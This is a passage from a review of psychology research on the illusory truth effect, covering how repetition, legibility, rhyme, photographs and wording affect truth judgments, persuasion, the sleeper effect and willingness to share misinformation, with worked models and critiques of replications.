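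A defender of the fluency account can reply that a contradiction feels hard to process, even in familiar words. That may be right, but it makes the two accounts hard to distinguish, because the referential account also implies that coherent statements are easier to process. They still differ on whether people use the feeling of ease as evidence or whether coherence produces both the ease and the belief. The colour experiments suggest that ease itself affects belief, because legible print makes a statement feel easier to process without adding any link between its concepts.

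Unkelbach and Rom ran five other experiments that are easier to explain by links in memory. The first three showed that the number of references and their coherence affect truth judgments. In the fourth, people judged entirely new statements truer if they shared references with statements they had seen earlier. The fifth created conditions in which, according to the theory, repetition should not influence truth judgments.

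In *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, Zhou and Ding (2025) extended the effect to conclusions that people had not read. For example, someone might read that the Po is longer than the Tiber and that the Tiber is longer than the Arno, and later judge whether the Po is longer than the Arno. A higher truth rating for this conclusion fits the referential account. But it could also come from ordinary reasoning, since anyone who remembers and accepts the two premises should accept the conclusion.

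These accounts are compatible, and the effect probably has several causes. For instance, familiar wording may matter most right after exposure, while links between concepts may matter most when people see the claim again in different words.

### Repetition and people who know better

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition raised truth ratings for both known and unknown statements. Early researchers had assumed that people would rely on how easily they process a statement only when they didn't know the answer. To test this, the study included statements that contradict common knowledge, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". It classified statements as known or unknown in two ways, by how well other people had answered the questions and by a separate knowledge check for each participant.

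Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of how people decide whether to answer "true" or "false". Both use three probabilities. K is the chance that a person finds and uses the relevant knowledge, F is the chance that she relies on fluency, and G is the chance that she guesses "true" when she uses neither.

In the knowledge-first model, the person searches her memory first. If she finds the answer, she gives it, and fluency has no influence. If she doesn't, she answers "true" when the statement feels easy and otherwise guesses. For a false claim, the chance of a "true" answer is

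$$P(\text{“true”}) = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G]$$

In the fluency-first model, an easy statement gets the answer "true" straight away. The person searches her memory only if she doesn't rely on fluency, and guesses if the search fails. The chance becomes

$$P(\text{“true”}) = F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

Suppose a person uses her knowledge 60 per cent of the time (K = 0.6) and guesses "true" half the time (G = 0.5). For simplicity, suppose also that she never relies on fluency for new statements but does for a fifth of repeated ones.

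| Claim | Model | New (F = 0) | Repeated (F = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Knowledge first | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| False | Fluency first | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| True | Either model | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Repetition adds 4 percentage points to belief in a false claim if people use knowledge first, and 16 if they use fluency first. The gap widens as knowledge improves. If knowledge were perfect (K = 1), repetition would add nothing in the knowledge-first model but the full 20 points in the fluency-first model.

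For true claims, the two models make the same prediction whatever the values of K, F and G. In both, a person calls a true claim "false" only if she lacks the knowledge, doesn't rely on fluency and guesses wrong. The probability of this is (1−K)(1−F)(1−G), whatever the order of the steps. Only false claims can therefore show whether knowledge or fluency comes first, and they show it best when people firmly know that the claims are false.

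Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fit their data better, and many later papers cite this result as evidence that fluency can override knowledge. In *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, Shechter and Klauer (2025) challenge that model comparison on two grounds.

One problem is that the data can't separate F from G in the original knowledge-first model, because they appear only in the combination F + (1−F)G. F = 0.2 with G = 0.5 makes the same predictions as F = 0.5 with G = 0.2. The other is that the model used one value of K for true and false statements. Shechter and Klauer argue that a true statement is a better reminder of the relevant fact because it matches what is stored in memory. A reader who sees a false statement has to retrieve the correct fact and then notice the conflict. When they changed the model to allow for this and reanalysed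 seven earlier data sets, the knowledge-first and fluency-first models did about equally well overall.

Shechter and Klauer also doubt that people knew many of the "known" falsehoods. A false statement could count as known if as few as 60 per cent of people in an earlier sample had answered correctly. In the individual knowledge check, participants saw the true and false versions together, and comparing them is easier than judging a false statement alone.

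Shechter and Klauer's own first experiment used 198 people and three kinds of statement, including falsehoods so implausible that few people would accept them. Repetition had the largest effect on true statements (d = 0.37), a smaller one on plausible falsehoods (0.25) and the smallest on implausible ones (0.17). The knowledge-first model fit these results well, but the fluency-first model fit poorly, even when they allowed repetition to make implausible statements easier to process by a different amount than the others.

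The second experiment is weaker evidence. Before judging a statement such as "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", 126 students in Germany saw either a helpful clue (helicopters need fuel and gliders don't) or an irrelevant one. Helpful clues made answers much more accurate but did not detectably reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit better than the fluency-first model, but its predictions differed significantly from the data. Repetition affected true statements more than false ones, the opposite of what both models predict.

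Both models also assume that people use either knowledge or fluency for a given answer. A person might instead combine them. When she judges an absurd claim, fluency might add a little to her confidence while knowledge subtracts a lot, so repetition would always have some influence but rarely change her answer. The small effect of repetition on implausible statements fits this possibility and the knowledge-first model equally well.

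Repetition still seems to have some influence even when claims are absurd. Big Think describes a study at UCLouvain in Belgium in which people gave slightly more credence to statements such as "Benjamin Franklin lived 150 years" after five repetitions. The evidence therefore supports the original finding that knowledge does not fully protect people, but gives much less support to the stronger claim that people consult fluency before they consult what they know.

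### Why new and repeated statements affect each other

A feeling of ease is informative only if it differs from what the reader expects. When a statement that is easy to process follows several difficult ones, the reader may notice the change and take it as a sign that the statement is true. The same statement can therefore seem truer there than in a list of equally easy statements, where ease gives no reason to believe one more than another.

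In 2009, Dechêne, Stahl, Hansen and Wänke found the illusory truth effect only when repeated and new statements appeared in the same list. This finding remains unconfirmed because too few experiments have shown repeated statements to one group and new statements to another.

Contrast might also explain why comparing repeated statements with new ones gives a larger effect than comparing them with their own earlier ratings. New statements could seem less true next to familiar ones, which would widen the gap. In the 1977 experiment, however, ratings of new statements stayed about the same once the list included repeated ones, so any contrast there must have worked mainly by raising belief in the repeated statements.

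The need for a mixed list fits the fluency account well, but it doesn't rule out recognition, because recognizing a statement sets it apart only when some of the others are new. Under either account, the standard experiment may overstate how much repetition would matter if people saw only familiar claims. But news pages and conversations usually mix familiar claims with new ones, so the mixed list may be the more realistic case.

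### Is it reasonable to trust repetition?

In many situations, a repeated claim is more likely to be true. People mostly say what they believe, and their beliefs about ordinary matters are more often right than wrong. A question such as when the ice cream cone first appeared also has only one correct answer, and people who are mistaken will often give different dates, so the correct date should come up more often than any particular error.

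Suppose there are eleven possible dates, all equally likely at first. Anyone who names a date is right 60 per cent of the time, and the remaining 40 per cent is spread evenly over the ten wrong dates. If one person says 1924, the chance that 1924 is correct is 60 per cent. If a second person independently says the same, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 10 \times 0.04^2} \approx 0.96$$

The calculation assumes that the two people are independent. If the second person is only passing on what the first one said, the chance stays at 60 per cent, as it does if the first person repeats the claim twice or ten times. When a source checks its claim and then repeats it, the new evidence comes from the check.

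In the standard experiment, the same experimenter shows participants the same sentence twice, so the second showing gives them no new evidence. They respond as if it did because a sentence can feel as easy to process after two readings of one report as after two independent reports. Relying on that feeling can be sensible among people who form their views separately, but it will mislead people wherever one source can easily repeat itself or many sources copy each other.

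The learning account's claim that ease goes with truth also has a problem. Experiments show that people find statements they know to be true easier to read than statements they know to be false, but when they don't know the answer, true statements feel no easier. People may therefore learn from experience to link ease with what they already believe. That link is useful when their beliefs are mostly accurate, but if someone has come to believe a false claim, later statements that agree with it may feel easier to process and so seem truer.

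## Does text that is easier to read seem truer?

Text that is easier to read sometimes seems truer, but the effect is usually smaller than that of repetition, and some well-known findings have shrunk or disappeared in later experiments. Repetition makes a claim easier to process and also leaves a memory of it, so experiments on repetition can't show what ease does on its own. Researchers test ease separately by making a statement easier to read the first time a person sees it, for example by printing it in a stronger colour, making it rhyme or replacing long words with short ones.

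### Colour contrast

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied the colour of statements but not their wording, so clearer wording couldn't explain any gain in belief. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and called the easier-to-read ones true more often than that.

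*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* puts this effect at d = 0.13, about a third of the 0.37 that Ye and colleagues found for repetition. If the 0.13 is standardised on each person's difference between the two conditions, an experiment needs about 460 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, twice as many as took part in the 1999 study.

Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported a larger effect of 0.51 in 2008, when they tested the idea that ease matters most when it is unexpected. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce this in two online studies that varied how many faint or clear statements people saw in a row. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier, but neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in contrast affected truth judgments.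 After combining their results with the published studies in a meta-analysis, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, found an effect of text contrast and compared it directly with the effect of repetition. Participants first rated how interesting 28 trivia statements were. They then saw paraphrases of those statements mixed with new ones, in high or low contrast, and rated how true or how pretty each one was on a six-point scale. In the second experiment, they learned which judgment to make only after the statement had disappeared, so they had to attend to both its meaning and its appearance.

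| Experiment | Judgment | High and low contrast | Repeated and new content |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (264 people) | Truth | 4.36 and 4.26 | 4.52 and 4.09 |
| First (264 people) | Beauty | 4.44 and 3.44 | No detectable difference |
| Second (102 people) | Truth | 4.32 and 4.08 | 4.61 and 3.79 |
| Second (102 people) | Beauty | 4.10 and 2.82 | 3.54 and 3.38 |

Repeating the content raised truth ratings more than three times as much as strong contrast did, while contrast had a much larger effect than repetition on beauty ratings. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can distinguish different kinds of ease and rely on the kind that seems relevant to the question. Schwarz (2018) had proposed that the same experience of ease affects both judgments, so people will probably find the same things beautiful and true. Contrast did have small effects on truth ratings, so that view could be partly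 right, but how easily people can see the letters clearly matters much less for truth than for beauty.

A reviewer in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) for the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues objects to comparisons of this kind. Repetition might affect how true a statement seems more than contrast does only because it makes the statement feel easier. The comparison then wouldn't show that ease of understanding matters more than ease of seeing. A fair test would first adjust the colours and the repetition until both made statements feel equally easy. The large effect on beauty shows that people noticed the contrast, but it doesn't fully resolve the objection, because pale letters on a pale background may look ugly however easy they are to read.

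*Processing of veracity cues* (2025) notes that there is little research on ease of perception and truth compared with repetition. The existing studies are consistent with contrast having no effect or a small one, perhaps only under some conditions.

### Rhymes, names and photographs

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) asked people how accurate various sayings were. Some people read "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and others read a version that ended in "unmasks". People judged the rhyming versions more accurate. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a 2017 literature review, lists this result among the evidence for fluency. The advantage shrank when the instructions told people to separate a saying's poetic form from its content. This fits the idea that readers give less weight to how easy a text feels once they notice an irrelevant reason for that ease.

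However, replacing "reveals" removes the rhyme and also weakens the contrast, because "conceal" and "reveal" are everyday opposites. Rhyming sayings may also remind readers of proverbs, which many people take as tested wisdom. Filkuková and Klempe (2013) used invented advertising slogans instead of traditional sayings. People rated the rhyming versions of commercial slogans as more trustworthy, but when different groups judged the two versions of public-information messages, both versions got good ratings. The effect of rhyme therefore has some support beyond the original study, though it seems to depend on the kind of message.

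Newman and colleagues reported in 2014 that people were more likely to believe trivia claims from sources whose names were easy to pronounce. Such an experiment keeps the claim the same, which is an advantage over experiments that use rhyme. But a name can suggest a nationality, and readers may trust some nationalities more than others. Schwarz (2021), citing the same work, says that a word's difficulty depends on the reader's native language, so a name that helps a claim in one country might hurt it in another.

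Photographs can make a claim seem truer even when they provide no evidence for it. A picture of a giraffe, for instance, doesn't show whether giraffes can jump. The usual explanation, described in *The photo-truthiness effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025), is that the picture makes the claim easier to process and brings related ideas to mind. In the original experiments (Newman et al., 2012), people saw the names of celebrities, some with a photograph of the person at work, and judged either the claim that the person was alive or the claim that they were dead. For unfamiliar celebrities, the photographs made people more likely to accept whichever claim they were judging, which rules out the simple explanation that a lively picture suggests a living person.

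Short written descriptions had a similar effect, so it isn't specific to pictures. These results don't establish that ease is responsible, because someone looking for a reason to believe a claim may find one in the photograph or description. Newman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the effect had replicated several times when each person saw some claims with photographs and some without, but that it disappeared when each person saw only one kind. The illusory truth effect may also depend on each person seeing both repeated and new claims.

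### Plain and needlessly complex wording

Oppenheimer (2006) tested the advice to avoid long words where short ones will do. He replaced simple words in texts such as application essays with longer synonyms and asked readers to judge the writers. Readers thought the writers of the more complex versions were less intelligent. A hard-to-read font had a similar effect. When the difficulty obviously had an irrelevant cause, such as a printer low on toner, readers overcorrected and judged the writer more favourably. These experiments measured opinions of the writer, though they are often cited as evidence that plain writing is more believable. A reader can think a writer is clumsy without doubting what the text claims.

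Other research has varied wording and directly measured how true statements seem. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that trivia statements seemed truer in concrete language than in abstract language. In *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons reported two preregistered replications of Hansen and Wänke's first experiment, both with enough participants to detect a small effect. In both, concrete wording made less difference than in the original study, and the results were compatible with no difference.

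Even a reliable effect of wording would be hard to interpret. A simpler version of an argument may persuade readers because they understand the reasons better. It may also sound friendlier, more honest or less expert, or make a different claim, as when "may reduce the risk" becomes "cuts the risk". Any of these differences could change belief even if readers don't treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. In *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024), Fort and Shulman simplified an article about technology regulation by replacing words such as "falsify" with words such as "reject". That substitution changes the meaning, because people can reject a claim without showing that it is wrong.

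Asking readers how easy the text felt doesn't solve this problem, because a clearer text will usually feel easier too. It helps to have other people check that both versions mean the same, as Vogel and colleagues did with their paraphrases. Researchers can also give some readers an irrelevant explanation for the difficulty, such as poor printing. This should reduce the difference in belief between the versions if it depends on the feeling of ease, but change little if readers believe the easier text because they understand the reasons better.

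Researchers also need to show that a simpler text feels easier. Fort and Shulman measured objective readability with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached to understand a text:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The formula counts only the length of words and sentences. Take this invented sentence:

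> The council closed the bridge because inspectors had found cracks in two of its supports, and it will stay shut until engineers have replaced them.

It has 25 words and 34 syllables, which gives a grade of about 10.2. The same news in five sentences has 25 words and 32 syllables, and its grade is only 1.5:

> The council closed the bridge after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports. It will stay shut until engineers replace them.

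Many adults would probably find the second version no easier to read, and some might find it harder. Without "because", readers have to work out why the council closed the bridge. The rewrite also removes an explicit claim about the cause, so if readers believe one version more than the other, the reason could be its content rather than how easy it is to read.

Fort and Shulman's rewrite lowered the grade level of their article from 15.1 to 8.8, roughly from university level to the end of middle school. But readers' ratings of how easy it felt to read rose only from 3.83 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale.

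### Does difficulty make people think more carefully?

If easy text encourages people to accept what they read, difficult text might make them stop and think. Alter and colleagues (2007) tested this with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five. The 40 students in the experiment did better when the questions were in a hard-to-read font, and the result became a popular argument for making some material deliberately difficult.

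Meyer and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, with thousands of participants in total. The difficult fonts slowed people down slightly but made no difference to how many problems they solved. The team also looked for benefits among people of different ability and in different settings, and found none. The original result was probably a chance finding in a small sample.

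Song and Schwarz reported a related result in 2008. People asked how many animals Moses took on the ark were more likely to notice that the question should have said Noah when it was printed in a difficult font. The analysis by Meyer and colleagues didn't cover this task, so it doesn't directly refute the finding, but it undermines the general claim that difficult print makes people think more carefully.

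Fonts may still affect judgments where ease seems more relevant. In another experiment by Song and Schwarz, people who read exercise instructions in a hard-to-read font expected the exercise to take more time and skill, and were less willing to do it. Readers can easily mistake the effort of reading instructions for the effort of following them.

### Tests on news and misinformation

Fort and Shulman asked whether a feeling of ease carries over to claims that people read afterwards. They randomly assigned 1,019 American adults to one of four tasks: reading the easy version of the article on technology regulation, reading the difficult version, naming two leaders of technology companies, or naming eight. Everyone then judged whether the same 20 statements were true or false, so differences in the statements' wording or content could not affect the comparison.

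Fort and Shulman measured accuracy with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is high when people call true statements true and false statements false. Calling everything true doesn't raise it. The calculation converts the two rates of "true" answers into positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other:

$$d' = z(\text{“true” to true statements}) - z(\text{“true” to false statements})$$

A person scores about 1 if they judge 69 per cent of true statements and 31 per cent of false statements to be true, and 0 if they can't tell the two apart. After judging the statements, participants also rated their confidence in their ability to understand current events, which the study calls internal efficacy.

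| Task | Felt ease (1 to 7) | Confidence (1 to 7) | Accuracy (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy article | 4.37 | 4.76 | 1.01 |
| Difficult article | 3.83 | 4.80 | 1.02 |
| Name two leaders | 5.34 | 4.70 | 0.95 |
| Name eight leaders | 3.58 | 5.00 | 0.96 |

The easy tasks felt easier, but they did not raise average confidence or accuracy. People who had to name eight leaders were more confident than people who had to name two, perhaps because recalling more names made them feel well informed. Fort and Shulman still conclude that ease can improve the detection of misinformation, because their analysis linked the easy task to accuracy indirectly, through felt ease and confidence.

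That path has three links. The easy article raised felt ease by 0.56 points after adjustment for people's political views and beliefs about evidence. Each extra point of felt ease was associated with 0.18 points more confidence, and each extra point of confidence with a d′ 0.05 higher. Multiplying the three numbers gives an improvement in d′ of about 0.005, which is far too small to matter in practice. The same calculation for the naming tasks gives about 0.016.

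Only the first link comes from random assignment. People who follow the news closely may find an article on regulation easier, feel more competent and spot more falsehoods, without any of these causing the others. Fort and Shulman accept that confidence might also have risen because people did well on the true-or-false test. The same analysis linked confidence to a stronger tendency to answer "true", so even if the links are causal, easier text would make people a little more accurate and a little more inclined to believe what they read.

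The study also doesn't support the opposite worry, that easy reading makes people careless about the next thing they see. It provides less evidence about whether people believe the easy text itself, because participants were not asked how true the article was.

*Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested whether headlines seem more credible when reasons to believe them come to mind easily. In the first of its two preregistered experiments, 128 people saw three real and three fake headlines that an earlier group had found neither clearly credible nor clearly incredible. For each headline, they had to write two or six reasons, either why it might be true or why it might be false. If people rely on ease, those who struggle to think of six supporting reasons should believe the headline less than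 those who need only two.

Listing six reasons felt harder than listing two (median difficulty 8.00 versus 6.83 on a nine-point scale), but the number of reasons had no reliable effect on credibility. In the second experiment, 135 people listed only supporting reasons, some with a limit of 20 seconds per reason. The time limit was meant to make them rely more on their feelings, but the number of reasons again had no reliable effect. Among people in both experiments who did the same task without a time limit, the difference in credibility was d = 0.08.

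The combined sample had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.53, but it could easily have missed one the size of the repetition effect, and almost certainly would have missed one as small as the original effect of colour contrast. Participants also found it hard to list even two reasons, so the experiments did not really compare an easy task with a difficult one. An earlier experiment by Ask and colleagues had found the predicted effect of ease when people judged the credibility of one person on video.

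The task also varies ease and content together. Someone who writes six reasons to believe a headline has a harder time than someone who writes two, but also produces more reasons to believe it. If the difficulty lowers belief and the extra reasons raise it, the two effects could cancel out. The first experiment gives some evidence that content mattered. People who had argued that the headlines were true rated their credibility 4.92 out of nine on average, compared with 3.65 for people who had argued that they were false. Some of that gap may come from participants who felt that their ratings ought to match the reasons they had just written.

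## Do repetition and easy reading change attitudes and behaviour?

Repeating an argument can make people agree with it more, but the increase depends on the quality of the argument and how much people care about the topic, and it can disappear if the repetition continues. Evidence about behaviour is scarce. In the studies that come closest to measuring it, people were slightly more willing to share a statement they had seen before.

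Petty and Cacioppo define persuasion in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986) as a change in attitude that results from a communication. A higher truth rating alone doesn't meet that definition. People can accept a claim without changing their attitude or behaviour, like the voter in the earlier example who found a passenger figure more believable but still opposed the tram line. The average that Ye and colleagues found for truth ratings therefore can't be used to estimate changes in attitude or behaviour.

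### Repeating a whole argument

In *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, Cacioppo and Petty (1979) played people a recorded argument up to five times in a row and asked how far they agreed with it. According to *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a summary of their second experiment, 193 students listened over headphones to a case for spending more on their university. Some heard that tuition fees would stay the same, and others that fees would rise by $70 a quarter. The students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale, spent three minutes listing what they had thought while listening, and wrote down the arguments they remembered.

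Students agreed with the proposal more after three presentations than after one, but their agreement fell after five, whether or not the proposal raised fees. The number of arguments they remembered was almost unrelated to how much they agreed, so better learning doesn't explain the rise. Their thoughts fit the results more closely, with counter-arguments becoming rarer and then more common, while thoughts about other things kept increasing.

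The usual explanation is that early repetitions give people time to take in an argument and see its force. Once they understand it, further repetition bores them or makes them resent the pressure, and they start to look for objections or let their minds wander.

The thoughts are weaker evidence than they look, because the students listed them after rating their agreement and may have been justifying the rating. The turning point between three and five presentations is unlikely to apply elsewhere, because hearing the same recording five times in a row is more tedious than meeting an argument five times in a month. When Hassan and Barber mixed short trivia statements together, truth ratings did not fall even after 27 exposures. Advertisers face the same problem, and Schumann (1990) tested whether varying the adverts for a product would help. Rewording an argument might keep some of the benefit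 of repetition with less boredom.

### When surface cues matter

According to Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, when people are willing and able to think carefully about a message's arguments ("elaboration"), their attitudes depend mostly on how good those arguments are. Otherwise, they rely more on surface cues, such as an expert's name or the number of arguments. The model also predicts that attitudes based on surface cues fade sooner, give way more easily to opposing arguments and predict behaviour less well than attitudes based on careful thought.

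Repetition could work in either way. It gives people more chances to think, which should help strong arguments and hurt weak ones, but it also makes both kinds familiar, and familiarity can act as a surface cue. This is a weakness of the model, because it can explain almost any result unless researchers say in advance how carefully people will think.

In *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009) showed students at a Californian university arguments for a compulsory final examination. Half read that their own university was considering the plan, and the other half read that a distant university was. The students then rated their agreement with arguments they had seen once before and with new ones.

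| Where the exam would apply | Arguments | First experiment (39 people, scale 1 to 7) | Second experiment (52 people, scale 1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant university | Weak and strong combined | 3.78 new, 4.57 repeated | 3.37 new, 3.84 repeated |
| Own university | Strong | 4.32 new, 5.17 repeated | 3.85 new, 4.15 repeated |
| Own university | Weak | 3.34 new, 3.20 repeated | 3.11 new, 3.21 repeated |

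Repetition helped both weak and strong arguments when the exam didn't affect the students, but only strong ones when it did. Both samples were small and the key interaction only just reached significance in each, so the pattern needs a larger test. The students rated the individual arguments, so any change in their support for the exam itself is an inference.

For the second experiment, Moons and colleagues also estimated how much careful thought and familiarity each contributed. Let C be the chance that careful thought decides the answer, and F the chance that a person agrees for automatic reasons, such as familiarity, when it doesn't:

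$$P(\text{agree with strong}) = C + (1-C)F$$

$$P(\text{agree with weak}) = (1-C)F$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C, and dividing the second line by 1 − C gives F. C was 0.16 when the exam was far away and 0.32 when it was close to home. F was 0.56 for new arguments and 0.67 for repeated ones. Moons and colleagues conclude that familiarity works automatically and that careful thought counteracts it when the arguments are weak.

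Their equations support a milder conclusion. With those values, repetition raises acceptance of weak arguments from 47 to 56 per cent among students with nothing at stake, and from 38 to 46 per cent among students who would have to sit the exam. It raises acceptance of strong arguments by the same amounts, because C is the same for new and repeated arguments. In this model, careful thought lowers acceptance of weak arguments but removes little of the gain from repetition, which doesn't match the average ratings in the table.

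Repetition may also change how carefully people think. In Garcia-Marques and Mackie's *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, the strength of a message's arguments affected how much people changed their attitudes when the message was new to them, but not when they already knew it. According to Claypool and colleagues, the message opposed government controls on industry to reduce acid rain, and people saw it up to five times. Earlier work by Cacioppo and Petty had instead found that repetition made people more sensitive to the quality of arguments.

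Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, tried to reconcile the two results. Repetition made people more sensitive to argument quality when the topic affected them and less sensitive when it didn't. Repetition should therefore help a weak argument most among people with little at stake.

The same reasoning applies to easy reading, because Petty and Cacioppo list comprehensibility, along with repetition, among the things that affect people's ability to think about a message. If easier wording mainly helps people understand, it should make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, but if ease works as a surface cue, it should make both more persuasive. Researchers could test which is right by writing strong and weak arguments in easy and difficult versions and measuring readers' attitudes. The studies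 of easy reading described earlier mostly measured truth ratings or opinions of the writer, although people who read exercise instructions in a difficult font were less willing to do the exercise.

Repetition doesn't always make a message easier to understand. A 2023 study, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change and ways to limit it. With repetition, people who were favourably disposed to scientific authority found the messages easier to understand and less tiring, and became more supportive of action. Those who were unfavourably disposed found them harder and more exhausting, and became less supportive. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that repetition raised truth ratings even for claims that went against people's convictions. The audiences and messages differed, but repetition may be able to make people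 rate a claim as truer and still make them less supportive of action.

### Liking and perceived consensus

In research on mere exposure, people usually see things that make no claim, such as nonsense syllables or shapes. They come to like shapes more even when the shapes appear too briefly to notice. A 2017 meta-analysis by Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises with exposure and later falls, much as agreement did in the 1979 experiments. Mere exposure might help a candidate whose name voters see often, but it wouldn't make her policies more convincing.

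Repetition can also make an opinion seem more popular. Weaver and colleagues reported in 2007 that people thought an opinion was more widespread in a group after one member had expressed it several times, even when they knew that all the statements came from the same person. The opinion came to mind easily, and people seem to have taken this as a sign that many others held it.

Perceived consensus could in turn affect attitudes. Petty and Cacioppo cite evidence that people become more confident in a view when others appear to share it. But Weaver and colleagues set out to measure what people thought the group believed. It is plausible that repetition changes people's own attitudes by raising perceived consensus, but this is an inference from two separate sets of findings.

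### Repetition that looks like advertising

People may resist once they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. In the newspaper interview about microcredit described earlier, frequent repetition of a single claim made people suspicious, which lowered their belief in it. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people also become more wary when surrounded by advertising.

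In an online experiment, 527 people read 60 statements about invented brands. Each statement was labelled "Advertising" or "Study", or had no label. For one group, 20 per cent of the statements were labelled as advertising and 60 per cent as studies. For the other group, these proportions were reversed. About a minute later, everyone rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones, all without labels.

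Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones, and the proportion of advertising made no detectable difference. Repeated statements that had been labelled as advertising were rated slightly less true than other repeated statements, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). In a second experiment, 519 people judged the truth of each statement as they first read it. The effect of repetition disappeared, regardless of the proportion of advertising, and the label now slightly lowered later ratings.

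The experiments varied how much advertising people saw in total, but not how often they saw any one claim, since each statement appeared only once before the final test. This may be why the results differ from those of the microcredit interview, where readers could notice that a claim was being repeated. A label seems to give little protection unless people think about truth while the label is visible. Bell and colleagues measured only truth ratings, so any effect on people's opinions of the brands or on what they buy is an inference.

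### The sleeper effect

A doubtful source usually makes a message less persuasive. In the sleeper effect, the message becomes more persuasive over time, as the link between the message and its source weakens in memory. Hovland and colleagues found during the Second World War that an army propaganda film had influenced American soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They first thought that the soldiers had forgotten where the message came from. But people in later experiments could still name the source, so the researchers proposed that people had become less likely to think of the source when they remembered the message.

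Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 12 points on a 100-point scale, while distrust of its source lowers support by 10, for a net gain of 2. A month later, the effect of the message has faded to 8 points and the effect of the distrust to 3, so the net gain is now 5, although people have heard nothing new. These numbers are invented, but they show how demanding the conditions for such an increase are. The message and the distrust must both have strong effects at first, and the effect of the distrust must fade faster.

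Many apparent sleeper effects are what Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) call "relative" ones. The gap between people who heard a trusted source and people who heard a doubtful one closes because the first group gradually becomes less persuaded, while the second group's views stay the same. In a true sleeper effect, the second group becomes more persuaded over time.

Researchers often failed to find the true sleeper effect. Capon and Hulbert (1973), in *The Sleeper Effect*, concluded that it might appear only under restrictive conditions, in groups divided by personality. Pratkanis and colleagues later ran 17 experiments and found it mostly when people learned the reason for doubt after the message rather than before. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and similarly found that persuasion grew over time when the arguments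 and the reason for doubt both had a strong initial effect. It grew more when people were able or motivated to think about the message and when the reason for doubt came after it. The effect is probably real, but it is not a reliable prediction for messages from doubtful sources in general.

Warnings about false news can produce a similar pattern. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, expected a warning to work for longer if it was shown before a false headline rather than later, but belief in the headlines still rose over two weeks. This result concerns belief, not attitudes towards the people or policies in the headlines.

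Forgetting the source is a weaker explanation for the illusory truth effect itself. As Henderson and colleagues point out, it predicts that the effect will grow as people forget where they read a statement, but in their experiment the effect shrank over a month.

### Opinions and sharing

Experiments on opinions seem closer to persuasion than experiments on trivia. Riesthuis and Woods count about 55 articles that cite a 1989 study by Arkes and colleagues as evidence that repetition makes opinions seem truer, although the test it reported narrowly missed significance. In Riesthuis and Woods's own third experiment, where people sorted statements by topic, repetition raised the average rating of general opinions from 4.67 to 4.79 on a seven-point scale, and of political opinions from 4.71 to 4.83. Both gains are smaller than the 0.2 points they had chosen in advance as the smallest difference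 worth caring about.

Their finding that repetition can lower the ratings of opinions is less secure. It comes from an analysis that included every new opinion but only the repeated opinions that the participant had labelled as opinions. People may call a statement an opinion partly because they doubt it, so this selection alone could lower the average rating of repeated opinions. When the analysis included all the repeated opinions, they were rated about the same as new ones.

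The participants rated how "truthful" each opinion was. Someone who gives a higher rating to "The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime" may have moved towards supporting the death penalty, but the experiments didn't measure support for it.

*The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* (Vellani, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring behaviour by asking people what they would share. In its first experiment, 160 people read 30 health statements, half of them false. They then went through these and 30 new statements twice, once to rate how true each was and once to rate how much they wanted to share it with people who might take part the next day. On a 100-point scale, willingness to share averaged 41.0 for repeated statements and 38.8 for new ones. For false statements alone, the averages were 27.8 and 25.8. True statements scored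 about 26 points higher than false ones, a difference more than ten times the effect of repetition.

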